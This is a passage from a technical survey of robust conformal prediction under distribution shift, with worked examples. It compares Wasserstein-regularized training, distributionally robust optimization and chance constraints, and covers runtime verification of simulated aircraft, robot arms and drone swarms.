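One can also leave the target level alone and train the model so that its scores shift less. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein-Regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, propose such a method for regression, called WR-CP. They start from a bound on the coverage gap, the absolute difference between the coverage on the calibration and test distributions:

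coverage gap ≤ √(2·L·W),

where W is the Wasserstein distance between the two score distributions and L is the highest density of the calibration scores.

No better bound in terms of L and W is possible in general. For uniform scores, L is 1, and a distance of 0.005 bounds the loss of coverage at 10 percentage points. Moving all scores between 0.8 and 0.9 to just above 0.9 produces a distance of 0.005 and lowers the coverage of the ordinary threshold from 90% to 80%.

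For many shifts, though, the bound is far too high. If normally distributed errors all grow by 0.1σ, the bound allows a coverage gap of 40 points, but coverage falls by only 2.2 points.

Xu and colleagues prefer the Wasserstein distance to total variation because it reflects how far the scores move. In their example, the calibration scores are uniform. One test distribution moves the top 5% of scores down by 0.05, and another moves the top 4% to the bottom of the range. Total variation is 0.05 for the first and 0.04 for the second, while the Wasserstein distances are 0.0025 and 0.0384. The second shift changes coverage at nearly every level, while the first changes it only at levels above 90%.

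A user interested in only one coverage level may prefer total variation to Wasserstein distance. The coverage gap can never exceed the total variation, which is 5 and 4 percentage points in this example. The corresponding Wasserstein bounds are 7 and 28 points.

The Wasserstein distance does track the average coverage gap over many levels. Xu and colleagues compared it with total variation, Kullback–Leibler divergence and the difference in mean scores, using the gap averaged over coverage targets from 10% to 90%. The Wasserstein distance had the highest rank correlation with this average on five of six datasets, between 0.57 and 0.90, and total variation had a slightly higher correlation on the sixth. Averaging over levels favours the Wasserstein distance, because the gap averaged over all levels equals that distance when calibration scores are uniform and test scores lie in the same range.

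#### Separating the two kinds of shift

Like Ai and Ren, Xu and colleagues separate covariate shift from conditional shift by using the scores of an intermediate population with test inputs and calibration labels. By the triangle inequality, W is at most the distance from the calibration scores to the intermediate scores plus the distance from the intermediate scores to the test scores. Weighting by the likelihood ratio removes the first distance, and training reduces the second.

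They also bound the two parts by the shifts in the data itself, each multiplied by a constant that depends on the model. The constant for the conditional shift is the largest ratio of a difference in scores to a difference in labels over all pairs of inputs. It is hard to use because the ratio is infinite if, for example, two houses have the same price but the model predicts one of them better. The algorithm does not need this constant, so the problem affects only the theoretical bound.

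WR-CP assumes that the training data come from several known sources, such as different regions, and that the test distribution is an unknown mixture of them. It has four steps:

1. Estimate the density of the inputs in the calibration set and in each source.
2. During training, weight the calibration scores so that their inputs resemble those of one source, and compute the Wasserstein distance between the weighted scores and that source's actual scores. Do this for every source.
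3. Adjust the model to reduce the sum of its ordinary prediction loss and a penalty proportional to the total of these distances.
4. After training, estimate the density of the test inputs, weight the calibration scores accordingly, and use their (1 − α)-quantile as the threshold.

Without the penalty, this is ordinary training followed by weighted conformal prediction. A large penalty makes the model's errors similar across sources, even if this makes them larger on some sources.

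#### Six datasets and a worst-case baseline

Three of the six datasets contain traffic speeds from Seattle, San Francisco and San Bernardino, with ten road segments as the sources. Two contain weekly cases of influenza-like illness in ten US states and ten Japanese prefectures. The sixth is the airfoil data, which Xu and colleagues split into three sources by sound frequency and altered to create both kinds of shift. They trained a small neural network in ten trials per dataset and tested it on random mixtures of the sources.

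Across targets from 10% to 90%, WR-CP reduced the coverage gap to 3.2 percentage points on average, and its prediction sets were 37% smaller than those of a worst-case baseline. The baseline covers every possible mixture of the sources, which amounts to using the highest of their individual (1 − α)-quantiles. It uses no Wasserstein or f-divergence ball, so the 37% reduction does not measure how WR-CP compares with the robust sets described so far.

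The baseline also provides more protection than WR-CP. It guarantees the target, while WR-CP's gap of 3.2 points can mean that a set with a 90% target covers 86.8%. For a fairer comparison, Xu and colleagues derived a guarantee that WR-CP's coverage on any mixture falls short of 1 − α by at most the largest shortfall or excess on any single source. They then lowered the baseline's target from 90% by that amount. The WR-CP sets were still 26.9% smaller on average. They were smaller on four datasets, about the same size on the Seattle data and larger on airfoil.

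WR-CP's sets were always larger than those of ordinary and weighted conformal prediction, because the penalty increases prediction errors. The size of the penalty matters a great deal, and Xu and colleagues varied it by dataset and coverage target. High targets needed larger penalties, so the average over targets from 10% to 90% probably makes WR-CP look better than it is at 90%.

At an 80% target, the weights made the prediction sets 28% smaller but increased the coverage gap from 2.3 to 3.1 percentage points. On the Seattle data, weighting an ordinarily trained model increased the distance between calibration and test scores, because the two kinds of shift had partly cancelled each other out. Errors in the estimated densities are another weakness. Xu and colleagues blame them for the poor results on the airfoil data, which has five input features and only 500 calibration examples.

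WR-CP thus reduces a coverage gap for mixtures of known sources, but it does not guarantee coverage over a Wasserstein ball, because a small distance between the sources' scores during training does not bound the distance to a new population outside those mixtures. The user also has to retrain the model. Combining the new training with the baseline's threshold does not help, because the retrained model's larger errors raise the highest quantile among the sources.

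### A ball around the calibration sample

*Risk-controlling Prediction with Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Iutzeler and Mazoyer, 2025, Transactions on Machine Learning Research) raises the threshold to protect against every distribution in a Wasserstein ball. The ball is centred on the empirical distribution, which gives each of the n calibration examples probability 1/n, so its radius has to cover both sampling error and distribution shift.

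They use the 2-Wasserstein distance, the square root of the average squared distance moved. Squaring gives long moves more weight, so a ball contains fewer shifts than a 1-Wasserstein ball of the same radius. In the uniform example, a radius of 0.005 gives a threshold of 1.00 with the 1-Wasserstein distance, 0.942 with the 2-Wasserstein distance, and 0.905 with the ∞-Wasserstein distance.

For each candidate interval width, the method computes the highest expected loss over the ball, and it chooses the smallest width for which this loss is at most α. If the loss counts missed labels, the interval has calibration-conditional coverage. Theorem 9 splits the radius r into a part rₙ for sampling error and a remainder r − rₙ for the shift. With a confidence chosen in advance, the miss rate is at most α for every test distribution within r − rₙ of the calibration distribution.

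The user cannot compute rₙ because it depends on unknown constants. For data with many dimensions, rₙ also shrinks very slowly as n grows. The theorem assumes that the data have lighter tails than a Gaussian, which rules out the Gaussian data in the paper's experiments.

Iutzeler and Mazoyer set the radius to c/√n and find c by experiment. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* notes that users usually choose a Wasserstein radius by validation or treat it as a tuning parameter. A value of c does not carry over to other problems, because the radius has the same units as the data. Someone who switches from dollars to thousands of dollars has to divide the radius by 1000.

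#### Results without a shift

The main experiment used a linear model with five inputs and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 20. Iutzeler and Mazoyer fitted the model on 500 examples, calibrated it on 250 and tested it on 250, repeating this 100 times. They aimed for 90% coverage with 95% confidence.

The method has two versions. In the simple version, only the labels move, and the worst case again pushes the covered examples nearest the interval's edge just outside it. The other version also lets the inputs move, but requires a smoothed loss and numerical optimisation. In tests, both gave adequate coverage with shorter intervals than risk-controlling sets based on the Hoeffding and Bernstein inequalities, two general bounds on sampling error.

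Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities are weak competitors. With 250 calibration examples, Hoeffding's inequality allows the interval to miss 5 of them, and the interval extends roughly 45 to either side. Bernstein's allows 8 misses and gives roughly 42. The exact binomial calculation, which needs no ball and no assumption about the distribution, allows 16 and gives roughly 37. For Gaussian errors of this size, the simple Wasserstein bound with the paper's radius of 0.894 allows about 12 and gives roughly 39. Without a shift, the binomial interval is the shortest of the four and has a guarantee that the tuned radius lacks. *A Unified Perspective* also finds the exact calculation sharper than Hoeffding's and Bernstein's bounds.

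#### Results with a shift

To test robustness, Iutzeler and Mazoyer added Gaussian noise to the test inputs, with a mean of 0.25 in the first feature and a standard deviation of 0.25 in all five. They report a shift of 0.612, the root-mean-square distance between the examples and their noisy copies. This is an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance, because another way of pairing the original and noisy examples may give a smaller value. Adding 0.894 for sampling error gives a recommended radius of 1.506.

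A radius of 0.5 was too small even without the shift. A radius of 1 was enough without the shift but not with it, and a radius of 2 was enough in both cases. The Hoeffding and Bernstein intervals were also long enough to keep their coverage after the shift, although this was not guaranteed.

The agreement with the recommended radius is less meaningful than it looks, because the allowance of 0.894 comes from the simple bound, which lets only the labels move, while the test shift changed only the inputs. Moving an input can change a linear model's error by as much as the distance moved times the length of the model's coefficient vector, so a model with large coefficients would need a much larger radius for the same noise. Theorem 9 therefore does not explain the success at a radius of 2, which is an empirical result.

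Iutzeler and Mazoyer warn that enlarging the radius by the full size of the shift is often too conservative, because Euclidean distance may be a poor measure of how much the loss increases.

#### Training and calibrating on the same data

If the test distribution lies in the ball, the bound holds for every model and every width at once. A user can therefore train the model to minimise the worst-case miss rate and calibrate it on the same examples, whereas split conformal prediction needs separate calibration examples. This is useful when data are scarce.

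Iutzeler and Mazoyer tested joint training with 200 examples and a fourth-degree polynomial. For every width they tested, it gave a lower worst-case bound and a lower miss rate on new data than fitting the polynomial first and calibrating afterwards. The jointly trained curves could look very different from the function that generated the data. A miss counts the same however large it is, so joint training left some points outside the interval in order to bring others inside. These models had better coverage at a given width but made poor single-value predictions.

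## Conformal prediction and distributionally robust optimization compared

Training a model against the worst distribution in a ball is the usual form of distributionally robust optimization (DRO). Zhou and Liu (2026), in *Rademacher Complexity for Distributionally Robust Learning*, state the problem for f-divergence balls. The user chooses the model h that minimises

max of E_Q[loss of h] over all Q with D_f(Q‖P) ≤ ρ,

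where P is the distribution that produced the training data. The worst Q puts more weight on examples where h has a large loss, so the trained model gives up some accuracy on easy examples to do better on hard ones.

Suppose nine in ten parcels arrive on the scheduled day and one in ten arrives ten days late, and a model has to predict the same delay for every parcel. Predicting 1 day minimizes the average squared error. A chi-square ball of radius 0.111 around this distribution contains distributions in which up to 20% of parcels are late, and predicting 2 days minimizes the worst-case average squared error over the ball. Compared with predicting 1 day, predicting 2 days raises the average squared error from 9 to 10 if 10% of parcels are still late, and lowers it from 17 to 16 if 20% are late.

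Robust conformal prediction keeps the prediction of 1 day and widens the interval. An interval containing only the on-time parcels would cover 80% of parcels after the shift, so a 90% interval has to extend nine days to either side to include late ones. An interval around the DRO prediction of 2 days would only have to extend eight days. Robust training can therefore make robust prediction sets smaller, although the models that Xu and colleagues retrained had larger errors and larger sets.

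The two approaches also need different amounts of data. For the chi-square divergence, Zhou and Liu's bound on the extra worst-case loss from training on n examples shrinks like n^(−1/4), and for linear classifiers it grows with the number of features. With n calibration examples, the coverage of a conformal threshold varies between calibration sets by an amount of order 1/√n, whatever the model and the number of features. For n = 10,000, these rates are 0.1 and 0.01, ignoring constants. The first rate comes from an upper bound, so the actual extra loss may be smaller.

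### Coverage as an expected loss

Coverage fits the DRO problem if the loss is 1 when the prediction set misses the true label and 0 otherwise, because the expected loss is then the miss rate. This makes the coverage target a chance constraint of the kind studied in operations research. Jiang and Guan (2013), in *Data-driven Chance Constrained Stochastic Program*, give the example of an investor who wants a portfolio to reach a target return with high probability. Conformal prediction solves a very simple problem of this kind by finding the smallest threshold t for which P(S ≤ t) ≥ 1 − α.

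The inflated level for chi-square balls follows from a general DRO bound. Zhou and Liu show that, with ρ scaled as it is here, the worst-case expected loss is at most the ordinary expected loss plus √ρ times the standard deviation of the loss. If a set misses a fraction a of the calibration distribution, its worst-case miss rate is therefore at most a + √(ρa(1 − a)). For a = 0.037 and ρ = 0.111, this bound is 0.1, so a threshold at level 0.963 keeps coverage at or above 90%.

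The jump in the 0–1 loss at the threshold matters for Wasserstein balls. Guo considers losses that are the maximum of several linear functions of the data, when the data can take any value. For these losses, the worst-case expected loss over a 1-Wasserstein ball of radius r is the average loss on the data plus r times the steepest slope. If house prices move by $500 on average, the average absolute error of a fixed prediction rises by at most $500. The miss rate can rise much faster, because moving a score by one dollar across the threshold changes its loss from 0 to 1.

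### A stricter risk level

Jiang and Guan studied chance constraints over f-divergence balls several years before Cauchois and colleagues applied such balls to conformal prediction. They start from an estimated distribution P₀ and require the constraint to hold with probability at least 1 − α for every distribution within a divergence d of P₀. They prove that this is equivalent to an ordinary chance constraint under P₀ at a stricter risk level α′. For the chi-square divergence and α below ½,

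α′ = α − [√(d² + 4dα(1 − α)) − (1 − 2α)d] / (2d + 2).

With α = 0.1 and d = 0.111, α′ is 0.037, so 1 − α′ is the inflated level of 0.963. For total variation, α′ is α − d in the scale used here. For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, it solves

d = α log(α/α′) + (1 − α) log((1 − α)/(1 − α′)),

which is the divergence between two hit-or-miss distributions. The worst-case quantile of Cauchois and colleagues is the same result applied to scores.

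Other balls also appeared first in this literature. In *Phi-Divergence Constrained Ambiguous Stochastic Programs*, Love and Bayraksan credit Erdoğan and Iyengar (2006) with studying chance constraints under the Prohorov metric, the distance that defines Lévy–Prokhorov balls. For Wasserstein balls, a stricter risk level isn't enough, because the worst case depends on how far the data lie from the unsafe region. The exact reformulation by Chen and colleagues is a mixed-integer conic program, which has yes-or-no variables and can take a long time to solve.

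Unlike the radius in robust conformal prediction, Jiang and Guan's radius allows for error in estimating P₀, so it shrinks as data accumulate. For a histogram with B bins and N observations, they suggest d = φ″(1)·χ²/(2N), where φ defines the divergence and χ² is a high percentile, such as the 95th, of the chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom. With 30 bins and 2000 observations, the Kullback–Leibler radius is 0.011, which raises a level of 0.90 to 0.938.

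This margin is large because the ball allows for errors in all 30 bins at once. A histogram with only two bins, hit and miss, would give a level of 0.913. An investor needs the larger margin, since each portfolio fails under different market conditions and the investor chooses one after seeing the data. A conformal user chooses only among nested sets, each containing all the smaller ones.

Jiang and Guan tested their method on stock returns from 2008 to 2011. In each of 100 runs, they picked four of 30 assets at random and rebalanced every 30 trading days, using the latest 2000 days of returns. With a Kullback–Leibler ball, final wealth averaged 1.118 times the starting amount, with a 10th percentile of 0.969. A portfolio that maximised the past average return averaged 0.991, with a 10th percentile of 0.499. They did not test an ordinary chance constraint, so it isn't clear how much of the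 improvement came from the ball and how much from having any risk limit.

### Raising the level or adding to the value

*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, published by Kehan Long, Jorge Cortés and colleagues in August 2026, compares the two approaches most directly. It treats both as ways to estimate a quantile from n scores, with a margin in case the calibration sample is unrepresentative. For this margin, conformal prediction takes a quantile at a higher level, while DRO adds a fixed amount to the ordinary quantile.

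Let δ be the acceptable probability of drawing a calibration set that gives less than 1 − α coverage. The two thresholds are

conformal: the quantile of the scores at level 1 − α + e, with e = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)),

DRO: the quantile at level 1 − α, plus r_n = (1/m)·√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

Both methods have calibration-conditional coverage of at least 1 − α with probability at least 1 − δ. With n = 1000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality gives e = 0.039, so the conformal threshold is the 940th smallest score. Using the exact binomial calculation instead lowers the threshold to the 916th smallest.

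The conformal guarantee assumes only that the scores are independent draws from one distribution. DRO also assumes that the scores lie in a bounded interval and have a density of at least m > 0 everywhere in it. It needs the density bound because r_n is the radius of an ∞-Wasserstein ball around the sample, which contains the true distribution only if every true quantile lies within r_n of the corresponding sample quantile. Where scores are sparse, a small error in the probability level causes a large error in the quantile, so the lowest density determines the radius. Normally distributed errors don't satisfy the density assumption for any m, because their density falls towards zero in the tails.

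Users rarely know m, and a tuned radius has no guarantee for the true distribution, as Long and colleagues point out. Even when m is known, the DRO margin is never smaller than the conformal margin in large samples, because the DRO margin depends on the lowest density anywhere and the conformal margin depends on the density near the target quantile. For uniform scores between 0 and 1, where these two densities are equal, the conformal threshold at n = 1000 is about 0.939 and the DRO threshold is about 0.943. For a normal distribution cut off at −1 and 1, the conformal threshold is about 0.84 and the DRO threshold is about 0.87.

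DRO always gives a finite threshold, whereas conformal prediction at this target and confidence needs at least 29 scores to give one with the exact calculation and 170 with Hoeffding's inequality. The DRO threshold can still be useless. For example, with a single uniform score, the certified radius is 1.36, so the threshold exceeds every possible score.

The exact calculation is also linked to operations research. The j-th smallest of n sampled scores is the smallest t that is at least as large as every score left after discarding the n − j largest. Long and colleagues note that the resulting guarantee matches one from scenario optimization, which replaces a chance constraint with constraints for sampled cases and may then drop some of those constraints.

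### When the upper tail is sparse

Suppose a user has 30 house-price prediction errors and wants 90% coverage with 95% confidence. The exact calculation then uses the largest error as the threshold. If the 27th smallest error is $40,000 and the three largest are $41,000, $42,000 and $43,000, the threshold is $43,000. If the three largest are $55,000, $90,000 and $200,000, it is $200,000. The true 90% quantile could be close to $40,000 in both cases, but in the second the higher level selects an extreme error.

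DRO with a radius of $15,000 gives $55,000 in both cases. This looks better in the second case, but we cannot confirm from the 30 errors that $15,000 is enough. A certified radius would be much larger. If errors range from 0 to $200,000, the lowest density is at most 1/200,000 per dollar, so r_n is at least $49,600. If the density in the tail is a tenth of that, r_n is nearly $500,000.

In simulations with 1000 exponentially distributed scores, Long and colleagues found that the Hoeffding threshold averaged 2.800, 22% above the true quantile of 2.303. A DRO threshold with a tuned radius averaged 2.483, 8% above it. For normal scores, the two thresholds averaged 21% and 10% above the true quantile, respectively.

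These figures make DRO look better than it is, because the comparison leaves out the exact calculation. The exact threshold, the 916th score, averages about 2.47 for exponential scores and about 1.37 for normal scores, where DRO gives 1.404. It is also lower than DRO's for the other three distributions in the simulation. Tuned DRO does better with 100 exponential scores, with a threshold of 2.860 compared with about 3.10 for the exact calculation. But Long and colleagues chose its radius by checking coverage over many samples from the known distribution, which a user can't do.

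### Images, exam questions and vehicle paths

The paper's three applications each used 1000 calibration examples and 1000 random splits, with a target of 90% coverage and 90% confidence. The first used ResNet-152 to classify ImageNet pictures into 1000 classes. The second used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model, to answer 14,042 four-option exam questions from the MMLU collection. It answered 71.7% of them correctly. In both applications, the score was one minus the model's probability for the correct answer.

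The third predicted where road users in nuScenes, a driving dataset, would be six seconds later. The model kept each one's speed and heading constant. The score was the distance between the predicted and actual positions, so a prediction set is a disc around the predicted position. The median score was 9.4 m and the 90th percentile was 23.8 m.

In the table, the percentage is the share of calibration sets that gave at least 90% coverage. The second figure is the average set size or the radius of the disc. The DRO radii were 0.02 and 0.03 for images, 0.002 and 0.003 for questions, and 1 m and 3 m for driving.

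| Threshold | Images | Questions | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary split conformal | 54.7%, 1.8 classes | 55.7%, 1.76 options | 55.4%, 24.0 m |
| Exact binomial | 90.4%, 2.0 classes | 89.1%, 1.84 options | 89.0%, 24.8 m |
| Bernstein's inequality | 99.6%, 2.4 classes | 99.7%, 1.97 options | 99.7%, 26.2 m |
| Hoeffding's inequality | 100%, 2.7 classes | 100%, 2.04 options | 100%, 26.8 m |
| DRO, smaller radius | 90.6%, 2.3 classes | 88.7%, 1.97 options | 92.9%, 24.9 m |
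| DRO, larger radius | 96.5%, 63.1 classes | 95.5%, 2.38 options | 100%, 26.9 m |

Each conformal threshold had the same average coverage on all three tasks: 90.1%, 91.2%, 92.7% and 93.4% in rows one to four of the table. The theory predicts this because coverage without a shift depends only on the rank of the score used as the threshold. The experiments are more informative about set size, which depends on the task. Among the methods designed for calibration-conditional coverage, the exact calculation gave the smallest sets. It leaves no slack, so its success rate should be close to its target, and the observed rates of 89.1% and 89.0% are within the error expected from 1000 splits.

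The larger DRO radius gave an average of 63 classes because in 6% of the splits it pushed the threshold above 1, which admits all 1000 classes. Without those splits, the average was 3.0. On the exam questions, the same thing happened in 16% of splits with a radius of only 0.003, because the model often gives the correct option a probability near zero and the ordinary threshold is therefore already close to 1. In the driving task, the score has no upper limit, so a larger radius just gives a larger disc.

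On that task, DRO with a radius of 1 m did about as well as the exact calculation. However, the radii that worked differed tenfold between images and questions, even though the score has the same definition and range in both. A user could not have reused the radius from one for the other.

### A radius for sampling error and a radius for shift

When the test distribution may also differ from the calibration distribution, Long and colleagues add an allowance for the shift to the margin for sampling error:

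| How scores may change | Conformal threshold | DRO threshold |
|---|---|---|
| No change | quantile at 1 − α + e | quantile at 1 − α, plus r_n |
| Each by up to ε | quantile at 1 − α + e, plus ε | quantile at 1 − α, plus r_n + ε |
| Each by up to ε, and a fraction ρ by any amount | quantile at 1 − α + ρ + e, plus ε | quantile at 1 − α + ρ, plus r_n + ε |

The last row is the Lévy–Prokhorov quantile with a margin for sampling error. More calibration data shrink e and r_n as 1/√n but do not change ε and ρ, because a larger sample of past houses contains no information about next year's fees. The conformal thresholds in the last two rows also guarantee coverage for every distribution in the ball around the calibration distribution, so such protection is not specific to DRO.

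In the earlier example of a $2,500 fee and 2% mistyped floor areas, the threshold for marginal coverage was the 921st smallest of 1000 scores plus $2,500. For 90% coverage with 95% confidence, the formula in the table raises the threshold to the 960th score plus $2,500. The exact binomial calculation is also valid here and lowers the rank to 935.

Long and colleagues tested these thresholds on ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur, fog and other corruptions to ImageNet pictures at five levels of severity. They calibrated on clean pictures. Under Gaussian noise, the coverage of ordinary split conformal prediction fell from 87% at the mildest level to 50% at the most severe. Under the mildest motion blur, its coverage was 87.4%.

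For that blur, the marginal Lévy–Prokhorov threshold with ε = 0.002 and ρ = 0.02 reached 90.7% coverage with a median of 2.5 classes, but only 74.5% of calibration sets gave at least 90% coverage. Adding the conformal margin for sampling error raised this share to 100%, with 96.0% coverage and a median of 6.8 classes. Part of the increase in classes was avoidable, because Hoeffding's inequality gives the 955th score as the threshold, while the exact calculation gives the 932nd. The DRO version returned all 1000 classes in 34% of trials. At higher severities, every method lost coverage because the shift grew but the allowance for it stayed the same.

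The driving data included two natural shifts. Calibrating in Boston and testing in Singapore made almost no difference, with a 90th-percentile error of 23.9 m in one city and 23.7 m in the other. When calibration used straight driving and testing used turns, that error rose from 20.2 to 29.7 m, and ordinary intervals covered only 66.9% of test cases.

To correct for the turns, Long and colleagues set ε to 8 m. The conformal threshold then averaged 31.1 m and covered 91.8%, and the DRO threshold was 31.5 m and covered 92.3%. But the ∞-Wasserstein distance is at least the difference between the two 90th percentiles, which is 9.5 m, so the turns lay outside the ball and the guarantee did not apply.

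Coverage held because the conformal threshold included a margin of nearly 3 m for sampling error, which made up for the missing allowance for the shift. With a hundred times as many calibration examples, that margin would shrink to about 0.3 m and the threshold to about 28.5 m, which is less than the 29.7 m needed, so coverage would fall below the target. A user who tunes a single radius until coverage looks right can run into the same problem, because it's unclear which part of the radius should shrink as n grows.

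### Radii from concentration bounds

A concentration bound limits how far a sample is likely to lie from the distribution that produced it, so it can supply the radius for sampling error. In the standard Wasserstein version, which Guo credits to Esfahani and Kuhn and to Fournier and Guillin, the radius for light-tailed data in d dimensions is

(log(c₁/δ)/(c₂n))^(1/max(d, 2))

once n is large enough. The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the dimension and the tails of the unknown distribution. Halving the radius takes four times as much data in one or two dimensions and 1024 times as much in ten. Conformal prediction avoids this growth by working with the score, which has one dimension.

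A ball of this radius contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − δ. When it does, the worst-case expected loss is an upper bound on the true expected loss for any decision the user chooses. Guo notes that the radius does not adapt to the dataset, so it can be larger than necessary. As n grows, the ball shrinks towards the calibration distribution, and DRO turns into ordinary optimization with no protection against a future shift.

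Guo instead learns the radius, as described earlier, and corrects it with split conformal prediction on past tasks. The ball can be centred on any forecast, as long as it contains the distribution of future outcomes with the chosen probability. If past forecasts were subject to the same kinds of change as the next one, their errors include both sampling error and shift, so one calibrated radius can cover both. As with the nine hospitals, this requires past and future tasks to be exchangeable. Outside simulations, users must also estimate the forecast errors, because they see only samples from the past outcome distributions.

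## Robust conformal prediction in runtime verification and robot planning

Engineers usually test a robot or an aircraft controller in a simulator first, where they can easily run thousands of trials. These trials provide plenty of calibration data, but from the wrong distribution, because the real machine behaves somewhat differently.

In predictive runtime verification, a monitor observes a running system, predicts the rest of its trajectory, and checks whether the system is likely to satisfy a specification. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) gives such a monitor a guarantee that holds for every test distribution in an f-divergence ball around the simulator's distribution.

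### Turning a specification into a number

STL stands for signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how a system should behave over time. One example in the paper concerns the altitude h of a simulated F-16 aircraft, in feet:

G_[0,105] (h ≥ 60).

G means "always", so the aircraft has to stay at or above 60 feet at every time step from 0 to 105. Every STL formula gives each trajectory a robustness value, which measures how far the trajectory is from violating the formula. Here, the value is the lowest altitude minus 60. A flight whose lowest altitude is 75 feet has a value of 15, and one that dips to 50 feet has −10. A positive value means the trajectory satisfies the formula.

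Longer formulas combine these values. "Eventually" takes the highest value over an interval instead of the lowest, and "and" takes the lower of two values. Each trajectory therefore gets a single number, which conformal prediction can bound.

### From a predicted trajectory to a lower bound

For the F-16, Zhao and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network on 500 simulated flights to predict the next five altitudes after step 100. The method then has four steps:

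1. For each calibration flight, compute the score, which is the predicted robustness value minus the actual one. A large score means that the prediction was too optimistic.
2. Assume that the distribution of whole trajectories after deployment lies within a divergence ρ of the simulator's. By the data-processing inequality, the scores then shift by at most ρ too.
3. Take the quantile of the calibration scores at the inflated level. For total variation, this level is the target plus ρ.
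4. During a new flight, subtract this threshold from the predicted robustness value to get a lower bound on the actual one.

If the predicted lowest altitude is 75 feet and the threshold is 9 feet, the lower bound on the margin above 60 feet is 75 − 60 − 9 = 6 feet, so the monitor reports that the flight should stay above 60 feet.

With a target of 80%, at most 20% of flights do worse than their lower bound. Zhao and colleagues add that a flight satisfies the specification with probability at least 80% if its bound is positive. That does not follow when only the flights with positive bounds are counted. If only half of all flights get a positive bound and all the errors occur among them, up to 40% of the flights that the monitor reports as safe could violate the specification.

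Zhao and colleagues created a shift by adding independent Gaussian noise to one simulated flight at each time step, with a standard deviation of 3 feet for calibration and 3.5 feet for testing. They used 2000 calibration flights and 100 test flights, and repeated the experiment 50 times. The total-variation radius was 0.142, which raised the threshold from the 1601st smallest score to the 1885th. Only the robust bounds reached 80% coverage.

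#### Finding out what may go wrong

A single lower bound does not show why a flight may fail, so Zhao and colleagues propose two interpretable versions, which bound every condition in the formula at every future time step. One puts a region around each predicted state and finds the worst value of each condition inside it. The other bounds the conditions directly.

Both versions divide the error at each future time step by a typical size for that step and use the largest result as the score, so one threshold covers all the steps. An earlier method by some of the same researchers divided the allowed failure probability among the steps. With a total-variation ball and an 80% coverage target, this division would require a radius below 0.04 for five steps and below 0.0004 for 516 steps.

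The interpretable versions give lower bounds that are more conservative than necessary. On the F-16, they reached 80% coverage even without the correction for the shift.

The second test used a simulated Franka robot arm, which had to pick up a box, show it to a human inspector, and put it down at a target location. The arm also had to move slowly near the inspector. The shift moved the range of the box's starting positions by one centimetre in each of two directions. The monitor observed 400 time steps and predicted the next 516. With 1500 calibration trajectories and an 80% target, the radius was 0.051 for the direct method and 0.076 for the interpretable versions, which both covered more than 80%. Zhao and colleagues excluded runs in which the arm failed to complete the placing task, so the guarantee does not apply to those runs.

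### Drone swarms

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, extend the method to groups of robots. They use spatio-temporal reach and escape logic (STREL), an extension of STL that can also describe the connections between robots. For example, a formula can require that a drone always have a short enough communication route to some drone that flies low enough to reach a ground station. The robustness value is still one number, so the four steps stay the same.

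The simulations used swarms of five, seven and ten drones flying between 14 obstacles. One drone had to avoid the ground and the obstacles, reach a goal and stay connected. The shift lowered the reference speed, which the drones try to match, from 6 to 5.9. Each of the 50 repetitions used 500 calibration and 100 test trajectories.

The table shows how far the radii raised the threshold in the experiments from both papers. All have an 80% target.

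| System | Calibration trajectories | Total-variation radius | Ordinary rank | Robust rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 | 2000 | 0.142 | 1601 | 1885 |
| Robot arm, direct method | 1500 | 0.051 | 1201 | 1278 |
| Robot arm, interpretable versions | 1500 | 0.076 | 1201 | 1315 |
| One drone, STL formula | 500 | 0.172 | 401 | 487 |
| Swarm of 5, STREL formula | 500 | 0.140 | 401 | 471 |
| Swarm of 7, STREL formula | 500 | 0.077 | 401 | 440 |
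| Swarm of 10, STREL formula | 500 | 0.145 | 401 | 474 |

For the single drone, the direct method's coverage was centred above 80%. For the swarm of five, ordinary conformal prediction fell short of the target. The interpretable versions were again more conservative, and the one that searches a region around each predicted state took 3.1 seconds per trajectory for five drones and 7.8 seconds for ten. The direct method took less than 0.1 seconds in both cases.

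Zhao and colleagues also compared three predictors on the swarm of five, with a target coverage of 70% and a radius of 0.217. In a single run with 100 test trajectories, the direct method covered 78% with the recurrent network, 69% with a convolutional network and 87% with a transformer. Both interpretable versions covered 100% with all three predictors.

The convolutional network's result shows that a total-variation ball is not always overcautious. The threshold was at level 0.917, and coverage fell about 23 percentage points below that, slightly more than the 21.7 that the ball allows. With 100 test trajectories, the standard error is about 5 points, so the excess does not contradict the theorem. But the change in speed apparently reduced coverage by nearly as much as a shift of that size can.

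### Measuring the shift on trajectories or on scores

The theorems in both papers assume a bound on the shift in whole trajectories, but the experiments measure the shift in the scores. Zhao and colleagues estimated a smooth density of the scores in each environment and computed the total variation between the two densities. They did this for the direct method and both interpretable versions and used the largest value as the radius, except for the arm's direct method, which had its own smaller radius. They used samples from 1000 flights per environment for the F-16 and 800 trajectories per environment for the arm. For the drones, they estimated the shift from the same pools of trajectories that supplied the calibration and test data, so good coverage was to be expected.

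The choice between trajectories and scores matters a great deal for the F-16. The total variation between noise with a standard deviation of 3 feet and noise with a standard deviation of 3.5 feet is only 0.07 for a single time step, but it grows as each step adds evidence, reaching 0.19 for five steps and 0.74 for all 106. An 80% target requires a radius below 0.2, so a ball large enough to contain the shift in whole trajectories would give no finite lower bound.

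The drones may be an even more extreme case. If their random starting positions are the only source of variation, the start determines the rest of the flight, and a swarm with a reference speed of 5.9 almost never follows a path that also occurs at 6. The total variation distance between the distributions of whole trajectories is then 1, although the estimated radii for the scores ranged from 0.077 to 0.217.

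For the robot arm, the two measurements are close. The controller is the same in both environments, and only the starting position of the box changes. The old and new ranges overlap in 90.25% of their area, so the total variation is 0.0975 if the starting position determines the rest of the run and few runs fail. Using 0.0975 as the radius in the direct method would raise the rank from 1278 to 1348.

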